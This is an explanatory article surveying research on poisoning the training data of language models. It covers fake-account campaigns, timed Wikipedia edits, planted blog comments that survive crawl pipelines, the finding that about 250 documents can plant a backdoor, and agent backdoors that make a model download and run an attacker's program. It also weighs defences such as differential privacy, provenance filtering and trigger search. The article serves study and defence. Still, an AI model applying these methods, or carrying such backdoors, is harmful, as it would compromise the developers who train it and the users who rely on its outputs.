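The spammer can restore the half share by opening 1,000 more accounts and moving one post to each. On X, the phone verifications would cost about $100. Equal weighting also wastes good data, because an expert who has answered a thousand questions counts no more than somebody who has asked one.

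The platform can try to catch the spammer by looking for accounts that act together. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates a recommender with 200 users and 1,000 items, and finds that penalising synchronised behaviour kept out more coordinated content than making the recommendations more varied. But the simulation gave the platform perfect information about which accounts were acting in sync. The researchers also warn that fans, civic campaigns and people responding to an emergency act in sync too, so they recommend slowing or reviewing such activity rather than suppressing it automatically. Detection of this kind would flag Hardt's freelancers as well as a network of fake profiles.

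### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the model. Researchers developed it to protect privacy, but the limit also makes the model hard for one person to poison.

In the usual method, the training program shortens any example's vector that is longer than a set limit, averages the vectors, and adds random noise. A number called the privacy budget sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller budget requires more noise. If the budget is 1, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome of training by at most e¹, or about 2.7 (apart from a small allowance for failure).

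Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested this on the résumés, two sets of images and a bank's marketing records, with budgets from 1 to 15. On all four, a group needed a larger share of the data to plant its signal when the budget was smaller. But the noise also made the models less accurate. The researchers conclude that a company can't use the noise to stop a group from significantly influencing its model without making that model uncompetitive.

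The guarantee also weakens quickly when one attacker has many accounts. With a budget of 1, the factor for 50 accounts is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, which is too large to be a useful limit. The accounts may have far less influence than that in practice, but the guarantee doesn't ensure it. To keep the factor for all 50 down to 2.7, the platform would need a budget of 0.02, a fiftieth of the smallest that Solanki and colleagues tried. Some companies use much larger budgets. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a budget of 14 in Apple's iOS 10, which allows a factor of 1.2 million for a single user.

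Some researchers consider strong differential privacy incompatible with accuracy in large models. In the worst case, the squared error of a private average grows roughly with the square of the ratio of weights to users. An accurate model would therefore need many more users than weights, but models with a trillion weights already have more weights than there are people on Earth. Developers often avoid the problem by adding noise only in fine-tuning, as Solanki and colleagues did with the résumés, but this does not remove poison the model absorbed in pretraining.

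Noise weakens honest groups as much as dishonest ones. Solanki and colleagues worry that platforms could use privacy as a pretext to resist collective action by users, but found no specific evidence of this.

### One person, one account

None of these defences can distinguish Hardt's freelancers from one person with 125 fake profiles. Proof of personhood could, because it gives each person one digital identifier that others can check. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it a gold standard. Existing approaches mostly approximate it through webs of trust, in which people vouch for one another.

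Such a system would leave a real group with its full share of users and reduce a Sybil attacker to one account. It would be less effective against compromised accounts, whose owners have already proved they exist, and against people who rent out their identities. An imperfect check might still make attacks more expensive. Photo ID rules seem to have helped raise the price of phone verifications in Japan.

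Identity checks would also burden honest users. Some have no documents or nobody to vouch for them, and others need to post without leaving a trail to their real names. That burden might be acceptable for voting on a chatbot's answers, but much less so for a forum about illness or life under a dictatorship.

An identity check on a forum helps a language model's developer only if it affects the text that the crawler collects. The forum could refuse posts from unverified accounts, or label posts from verified accounts in a way that the curation pipeline keeps. If it does neither, the developer does not know who wrote the documents and can limit only how much each document or website contributes to the training data.

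## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough for one simple backdoor, even when they trained a larger model on over 20 times as much clean data. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. By that measure, fake accounts would have little chance of affecting pretraining, because even 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens.

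### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Most poisoning experiments start with the poison already in the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could put it there.

Many large image datasets list only web addresses and captions, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. By then, some of the domains have expired and anybody can buy them. For $60 a year, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets. On a private copy of one dataset, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

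An attacker can poison Wikipedia without owning a domain. Developers usually train on the snapshots it publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot software copies a page before they revert a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. The software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate to within about half an hour when it would copy each one. They compared these estimates with how quickly volunteers had reverted past edits and concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

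The researchers made no edits, because they considered doing so unethical. They acknowledge that limits on editing and bans on internet addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. As a defence, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot by a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before publishing it. It could also copy the articles in random order, though Sybil accounts could weaken that defence by restoring a bad edit whenever someone removed it.

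### A thousandth of the training data

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, used the Wikipedia estimate to argue that an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of a training set. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data for OLMo, an open language model, and 6.5% of that is a little under 0.3% of the whole. (The share would be much smaller today in Dolma 3, a newer open collection. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of its documents.)

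The researchers pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean data, first by fine-tuning them on example conversations and then by preference training. They tested four attacks separately:

| What the poison taught | Trigger? | Effect on the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
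| Repeat the prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Obey harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | A consistent lean towards the planted answer |

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gibberish attack at lower poison rates. Poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, or a million tokens, still had a clear effect after all the later training. But like vgel with the invented app, they changed the amount of poison and kept the total data fixed, so they couldn't tell whether the percentage or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

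### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, also varied the amount of clean data. They pretrained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For each size, they followed a common rule for using computing power efficiently and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each setup, for a total of 72.

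Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then a long run of random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tested no number in between, so the minimum could be well below 250.

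The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The extra clean data did not protect the larger models, probably because it rarely contained the trigger, like the honest résumés in the freelancer experiment. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may partly offset the dilution.

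The older experiment fits this result more closely in number of tokens than in percentage. The million tokens that worked for Zhang and colleagues are two to three times 420,000, while their share of the training data, 0.001%, is about six times 0.00016%.

Commercial training sets are much larger than any in the experiment. A set of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times as large as the one the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on, and 250 such documents would make up about one in 24 million of its tokens. Applying the result to today's leading models therefore requires a long extrapolation.

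### Switching to German

To check that the pattern wasn't limited to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued pretraining from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training passages, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned passages the model was trained on. It made little difference whether the poison was introduced a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end.

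The same held for fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. The formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in data requires about a sixth more poisoned examples.

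The number depends on the training settings. When the researchers made each adjustment to GPT-3.5's weights 16 times as large, they needed 20 poisoned examples instead of 90. An outside attacker therefore can't be sure that 250 is the right number for the next model.

### What later training removes

None of the 72 models went through the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show that the backdoor would reach users. In the Pythia tests, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. The researchers then fine-tuned poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. A hundred examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia.

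That test favours the defender, because the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training also contradicts a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, which may be why that attack failed for Zhang and colleagues while the gibberish attack survived. They suggest that their models may instead have had too little training to learn such a complicated behaviour properly.

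Later studies differ on how much clean training helps. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted in fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in programming agents, but reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, sometimes strengthened what remained of them.

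Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent download and run the attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary name that could appear in the user's own file paths, so the attacker didn't have to place it anywhere after training.

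With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. Preference training and reinforcement learning barely reduced the effect in the largest agent.

The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing that mentioned the rule as a fact. Poison that imitated a conversation, as in the 2024 experiment, produced the command on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training can replace a habitual response without correcting a false rule the model has learned about what a situation requires. If so, an attacker may do better with plausible posts than with text that looks like an attack.

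However, the 0.1% came to 500,000 documents. With only 2,500 documents and a rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for a matching agent trained on all 500,000. The smaller set contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment did. A behaviour that is harder to teach may therefore take far more poisoned text. But part of the difference between the two experiments could come from the later training, which the gibberish models never had, and the 1.4% comes from a single training run.

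### From documents to posts

Anthropic says the 250-document result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. The length of the documents is another problem for someone with only social-media accounts. Supplying the same 420,000 tokens would take 4,200 comments of 100 tokens, and the experiment doesn't show whether these would work as well as 250 long documents.

At the 2022/23 price of five cents each, 4,200 comments would cost €210, so money is not the main obstacle. But Souly and colleagues put their poison straight into the training set, and most comments on the web never reach one. Moderators are also likely to delete random word fragments, and a developer can remove them by having a language model rewrite web pages before training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that such rewriting eliminated gibberish poison but kept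 about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

### Opinions, false facts and general damage

A planted opinion has to compete with what honest people write about the same subject, so the number of documents needed might well grow with the training set. The same study offers a way to check this, because its researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the planted texts did so slightly more than half the time.

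The study reports the poison as a share of tokens. Since each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the shares can be converted into amounts:

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% poison: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001% poison: +11.1 points |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
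| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

In each row, the poison's share of the larger model's data was a tenth of its share of the smaller model's, yet the two models shifted by nearly the same amount in three of the four rows. Before fine-tuning, belief manipulation also seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share, at least in models this small. The 560,000 tokens would be roughly 11,000 comments of about 50 tokens each.

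Most of the shift disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. Afterwards, the largest model leaned only two or three points towards the planted side at all three poison rates. Texts without conversational labels, which look most like ordinary posts, left no measurable bias in that model. Larger models generally lost more of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but they had poisoned 100 million tokens, spread over 100 comparisons.

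Making a model accept a false fact can also take a lot of text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), it typically took fine-tuning on 2,000 to 10,000 invented documents, averaging 500 tokens each. Less plausible facts required more. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), the model Qwen3-8B accepted false facts 8% of the time after training on one document per fact, 28% with 100, and only 32% with 500. Both studies fine-tuned finished models, so they don't show how many documents it would take in pretraining.

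General damage does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

increase = C × ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Simple theory says that a should be 2. Clean training brings the weights to the bottom of a valley, where the error is lowest. A little poison moves them away by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the error grows with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so the simple theory leaves something out. But for a given model and stage of training, the damage still depends on ε. An attacker who wants to make a model worse for everybody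 therefore needs more text as the training set grows.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A developer who failed to filter out the poison can still search the model for its effects. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then tested candidate triggers. It could recover single-token triggers if the model had properly learned the backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the planted token ranked first among the candidates and overcame the model's refusals 97% of the time. Some unplanted tokens also had high success rates, so distinguishing them from the planted one required a further test. Longer triggers are much harder to find this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases.

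*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) proposes training a model to neutralise backdoors without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones.

Belief manipulation involves no trigger to search for and no dangerous command to block. A developer could test whether a model favours Boeing over Airbus, but would first have to suspect that someone had tried to influence that comparison.

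## Comments that reach pretraining data through web crawls

In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, researchers put the documents directly into the training set. Comments posted under blog articles have to reach it first, and most will not. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf and colleagues, July 2026), which also contains the Boeing and Airbus experiment, estimates how many are lost. Its method, HalfLife, measures the share of planted comments that survives each step from the web page through the crawler and the curation pipeline, then multiplies the shares.

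### What the crawler collects

Graf and colleagues used pages from Common Crawl, which publishes a new crawl roughly every month. Common Crawl lists 2.16 billion pages in its October 2026 crawl. It generally archives a random selection of each site's pages, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a comment can miss a crawl because the crawler skipped the page. Return visits are common, though. In *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Vaughan and Nagel (2025) report that 783 million of that crawl's 2.16 billion pages were at addresses the crawler had never visited, which means the other 64% were pages it had visited before. Someone who comments under an old article therefore has a fair chance that the crawler will come back, but can't know when.

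The crawler saves the HTML file that a site sends but does not run the scripts in it, so it misses any text that the scripts would fetch in a browser. Many pages load part of their text this way. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, audited Common Crawl in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). It spot-checked several archived pages from a group of pro-Chinese propaganda sites that loaded their articles by script, and found no article text in any of them.

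Buying advertisements to put text on other people's pages fails for a similar reason. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that a script was meant to fill. The researchers then opened 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but three quarters of them were in separate frames whose contents the surrounding page can't read. A few slots contained readable text, but it was Google's suggested links and stray code rather than anything an advertiser had written.

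Comments are different because most sites put them directly into the HTML.

### From the page to the training set

Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages, or about 6,200 pages.

The 3.4% share is hard to reconcile with another count in the same study. In 100 files from the December 2025 crawl, the researchers found 372,883 pages with some kind of comment system. Vaughan and Nagel's figures imply that a file holds about 21,600 pages, so about 17% of the 2.16 million pages in those files had a comment system. Only 84,429 pages, or 3.9%, accepted comments from people without an account. The 3.4% and 3.9% figures roughly agree if the 3.4% covers only pages that don't require an account. If it doesn't, the estimate may leave out many pages where an attacker with accounts could post.

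The next step is text extraction, in which a program strips a page's menus, buttons and formatting and keeps what looks like the main text. The researchers inserted comments into saved pages and ran an extractor on them, and 71.9% of the comments remained. They also set up their own copies of WordPress, which ran 85% of the pages with comments, to check that the extractor would keep a comment posted in the ordinary way. It kept a test comment on a travel blog that began "I am Llama", using the name of Meta's model.

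The pages then went through filters from the pipeline that produced Dolma 3, the training data for the open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the pipeline started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Simple rules removed spam sites and pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetitive, and a language classifier kept only English pages. These steps left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document for quality. Its examples of good text included conversations with chatbots and plain-language explanations.

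In HalfLife, three successive rounds of filtering let through 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them:

| Step | Share that survives | Out of a million crawled pages | To end up with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crawler saves a page | – | 1,000,000 | 190,000 |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 | 6,300 |
| The comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 | 4,600 |
| The page passes the first filters | 28.8% | 7,000 | 1,300 |
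| The page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 | 530 |
| The page passes the last filters | 47.1% | 1,300 | 250 |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.13%, so someone who tried crawled pages at random would have to visit about 190,000 of them to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Most of these pages have nowhere to comment, so that person would post only about 6,300 comments. At five cents per fake comment, the price in the 2022/23 study, the comments would cost about €315.

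Much of the loss comes from the language filter, which removes non-English pages regardless of their comments. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all crawled documents pass the English test in a similar pipeline. On English pages, roughly one planted comment in ten would survive, compared with one in 25 across all pages, so getting 250 documents through would take about 2,600 comments.

The filters remove so few of the remaining comments because they work on whole documents. A forty-word comment under a good article barely changes the article's quality score. Deduplication doesn't help much either, since it mostly detects copies of whole pages or long passages. It can even favour the attacker. When Dolma 3's developers found several nearly identical documents, they kept the one with the latest crawl date. If a page had gained a comment since the previous crawl, they would have kept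 the version with the comment.

### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% figure with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't establish that comments could supply about twice as much of the training data as Wikipedia does.

The 0.067% is Wikipedia's 6.67 million documents divided by the 9.97 billion in the filtered collection. The 0.13% is a share of the pages the crawler saved, before filtering. Most of those pages never reach the training set, whether or not they have comments.

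To compare both on the same basis, suppose that an attacker comments on every page that allows it, and that these pages pass the filters as often as other pages. The comment would then appear in about 2.4% (3.4% × 71.9%) of the web documents that remain after filtering. That is 36 times Wikipedia's share, so the mismatch understates how important comments could be.

The gap narrows further when measured in tokens. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the average web document in the collection has about 840. Comments in 2.4% of the documents would make up roughly 0.14% of the tokens, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia.

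An attacker could not easily fill all of this available space. Commenting on 3.4% of a single crawl would take 73 million comments, which would cost about €3.7 million at five cents each. Wikipedia looks more efficient for an attacker who wants only 250 poisoned documents, because 250 well-timed edits might be enough if they all ended up in the data.

Comments are harder to defend than Wikipedia, which has a single publisher and many volunteers watching it. The pages in the December 2025 crawl came from 46 million hosts, and no one is in charge of all their comment sections.

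### Why 6,300 comments may not be enough

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each. A surviving comment is about a thirtieth as long and appears within a document that someone else wrote on a different subject.

If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned tokens, the attacker needs 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting about 213,000 if one in 25 survives. If it depends on the number of separate documents, 250 surviving comments might be enough, which means posting 6,300. Nobody has tested a backdoor made of short comments in pretraining, so the number needed could fall between these figures or outside them.

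Gibberish is also a poor choice for a comment because it rarely survives when a developer has a language model rewrite the pages. To test such rewriting, Graf and colleagues inserted each of the four attacks from the 2024 pretraining experiment by Zhang, Rando and colleagues into at least 250 pages that had passed the filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every page, one paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

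| What the poison was meant to teach | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gibberish | The trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeat the prompt | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Obey harmful requests | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Obey harmful requests | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Prefer one company to another | The claim | 65.3% |

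Paraphrasing is meant to keep the meaning and change the wording, so it removes poison that depends on exact wording. In the attack on a model's refusals, most of the harmful answers survived but few of the triggers did, so the model would train on harmful text without learning to connect it with a secret phrase.

A claim that Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus can survive rewriting because it doesn't depend on exact wording. The rewriting model was used to improve the prose, which doesn't require removing opinions. Belief manipulation is therefore the more realistic aim for an attacker who can only post comments, and Graf and colleagues chose it for their training experiments.

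### Boeing, Citroën and Pfizer

The planted texts in the training experiments favoured Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. One text answered a question about driving on rough roads by recommending Citroën. Each text came in three formats. One labelled the speakers as user and assistant, as in a chatbot conversation, and another labelled the question and answer Q and A. The third had no labels, so it looked most like a comment someone might post under an article.

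Before fine-tuning, all three formats worked about equally well. At the highest poison rate, 0.1% of the training tokens, every model shifted 17 to 21 points towards the planted brand, regardless of model size or format.

The format mattered more after fine-tuning on clean conversations. These are the shifts that remained at the same poison rate, in percentage points:

| Parameters | User and assistant | Q and A | No labels |
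|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +7.4 | +8.1 | +9.0 |
| 150 million | +5.6 | +4.6 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +4.9 | +4.2 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +2.6 | +2.2 | −0.3 |

The plain texts left the strongest bias in the smallest model but none in the largest. The bias from the labelled texts lasted longer in the largest model, perhaps because those texts resembled the conversations used in fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues point out that labels are easy to filter out, so the labelled texts are also the ones a developer can most easily remove.

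Even the shift of two or three points that remained in the largest model may be partly chance. With the user-and-assistant format, the shift after fine-tuning was 2.3 points at the lowest poison rate, 3.3 at the middle one and 2.6 at the highest. The highest rate was a hundred times the lowest, so it should have produced a larger shift if the planted texts were still having an effect. Unpoisoned models of different sizes also differed by about five points in how often they preferred the same brands.

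Combining the two halves of the study gives a rough price for manipulating a model's beliefs. The lowest poisoning rate in the largest model was equivalent to the tokens in around 11,000 comments. With one comment in 25 surviving, an attacker would have to post about 280,000 comments, which would cost €14,000. This would make a small model lean 11 points towards Boeing until someone fine-tuned it.

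A company or a government could easily afford that, but it would gain very little. The calculation also assumes that short comments scattered over thousands of pages work as well as the texts in the experiment. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn more from each comment. Fine-tuning might also remove more of what it learned, if the trend in the table continues.

### Other pipelines

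Graf and colleagues measured survival in one pipeline, but replacing a single part of a pipeline can greatly change which pages survive. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same filters on text from three popular extractors. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, only 39% survived with more than one. Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard tests of language understanding, so a developer has little reason to prefer one extractor, and an outsider can't easily guess which pages will be in the data.

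Li and colleagues recommend using several extractors and keeping every page that survives with at least one of them. This gave up to 71% more text. It might also give a planted comment more than one chance to survive.

Poison that people have really put on the web shows similar differences. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI aim at crawlers. These tools need a website and no fake accounts, but their text goes through the same filters as a comment would. Poison Fountain serves text and computer code with deliberate mistakes. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of pages full of machine-made nonsense. The researchers ran both through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines for text, along with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl:

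| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text did better than ordinary web pages in two of the pipelines, mainly because only 28% of the unfiltered pages were in English.

The bottom row suggests how far Graf's estimate could change. If 71.9% of comments survived extraction in these pipelines too, and pages with comments passed as often as others, getting 250 documents through would take about 2,300 comments with C4, 4,000 with FineWeb and 174,000 with DCLM. The DCLM figure is especially uncertain because it rests on only about four pages, 0.2% of a sample of 1,904.

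None of the filters checked whether a text was true. Three reviewers found at least one serious mistake, such as an invented fact or a program that did the opposite of what it should, in 68% of a sample of Poison Fountain's output. Yet a quality classifier from the DCLM pipeline passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The researchers filtered code with the pipeline behind StarCoder2, which kept 93.6% of the poisoned files and 95.0% of ordinary code files from GitHub. Filtering reduced the share of faulty files from 66.5% to 65.2%.

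Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also looked for this output in real datasets. In six crawls from the first half of 2026, they found 564 different documents from three sites run by the tools' own developers. They then searched part of FineWeb, a public training set, for 36 Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had saved in 2025, and found one. Their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages. At that rate, about one of the 36 would be expected to remain.

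That page is the best evidence that estimates like HalfLife's are the right order of magnitude. But it is only one page among more than 443 million documents, and nobody has shown that it changed any model.

### What the estimate leaves out

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They therefore assumed that a comment would be on the page when the crawler arrived. On a real blog, a spam filter may block the comment or the owner may soon delete it. The researchers looked for comment forms in the HTML, which doesn't show these protections, and they acknowledge that they may have overestimated how many pages an attacker could use.

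This missing step could easily matter more than the others. If nine out of ten fake comments disappeared before the next crawl, the attacker would have to post 63,000 instead of 6,300. The proportion probably varies a lot between abandoned blogs and newspapers with paid moderators.

The estimate is also a poor guide to large social platforms. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl explained in a forum thread, *Inquiry Regarding Missing Websites in Common Crawl* (2025), that the crawler skips sites that block it in robots.txt and publishers that have sent legal letters. Posts on a platform that blocks the crawler can still reach a developer by other routes, which HalfLife doesn't measure. Companies with their own crawlers may also visit different pages, return more often and filter differently.

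Finally, an archived page does not necessarily reach a model's training data. DFRLab drew this conclusion after checking Reliable Russian News, a Russian propaganda site from which Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages in 2023. The auditors gave the opening sentences of the site's articles to Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, and it could not reproduce the rest of any article. The test can't show that Meta filtered these pages out, however, since a model can train on a text without memorising it.

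### Smaller languages

Pages that fail an English filter can still end up in other datasets. *FineWeb2* built its multilingual dataset from the 60% of crawled text that the English version had excluded. A planted comment in Estonian would be useless against Olmo 3, but it could reach a model trained on Estonian text.

Graf and colleagues think models trained on languages with little available text are more exposed, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text. DFRLab likewise expects propaganda to have more effect outside English, where models have less training data.

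The argument is plausible, though neither group tested it. The size of the language may not matter much for a backdoor with a rare trigger, since the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. It matters more for a false claim about a local politician, which hundreds of honest articles might contradict in English but only three in a small language. A small language also helps an attacker who only wants to make the model worse, because general damage does depend on the share of poisoned documents.

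Developers of open models in any language face a related problem. They publish their sources and filtering tools so that others can check and reuse them, but attackers can read the same documentation. Graf and colleagues leave open how much this would help an attacker.

### Defences in the pipeline

The most direct defence is for developers to remove all comments during extraction, or to keep them but filter them more strictly than the article above. Trafilatura, the extractor that FineWeb uses, already has a setting to include or exclude the comments at the bottom of articles. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text*, which Dolma 3 uses, lists a similar option.

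Removing all comments would also remove useful text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of web pages to predict which mixture would work best. They predicted that the best mixture for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, would include more academic writing and more question-and-answer forums. Users post nearly all the text in a forum, so a rule against user-generated content would leave almost nothing.

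A gentler approach is to give less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account, which Graf and colleagues call provenance-aware filtering. The developer would need to know what kind of page each document came from. Wettig and colleagues built a classifier that sorts pages into 24 formats. Olmo 3's developers used a companion classifier that sorts pages by topic, but not the format classifier.

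The format labels would help only partly. The classifier gives each page a single label, so a news article with a planted comment underneath would presumably still be labelled a news article. Wettig and colleagues also had to merge comment sections and discussion forums into one category because the language models they used for labelling had trouble distinguishing them. A simpler signal would be the comment form, which Graf and colleagues could detect in the HTML, but the pipeline would have to record it before extraction discards the HTML.

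Developers could also compare crawls of the same page over time. If a page from 2019 has a new paragraph in its comment section in 2026, it deserves a closer look, especially if a thousand other old pages gained a comment about the same airline in the same month. Common Crawl keeps its old crawls public, and deduplication already brings together different versions of a page. Dolma 3's developers could have compared those versions before they kept the latest.

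The method has gaps, because more than a third of the pages in the December 2025 crawl had no earlier version. Honest people also comment on old articles, and a filter that treated every new comment as suspect would gradually make the data out of date. The method would work best against an attacker who posts quickly, since comments spread over two years would be harder to notice.

DFRLab recommends auditing the archive for known propaganda sites and removing them before training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues make a similar suggestion for the anti-AI tools, whose users often announce the site addresses on Reddit. Blocking a whole site is straightforward when all of its content is poisoned. But blocking a cooking blog because of a planted comment would also remove the recipes, and people who plant comments have no reason to announce where the comments are.

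Developers can also test code by running it, but prose is harder to check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the mistakes in Poison Fountain's output, and the models' verdicts agreed only weakly to moderately with those of the human reviewers. Checking for mistakes also wouldn't catch a comment that only gives an opinion about Boeing.

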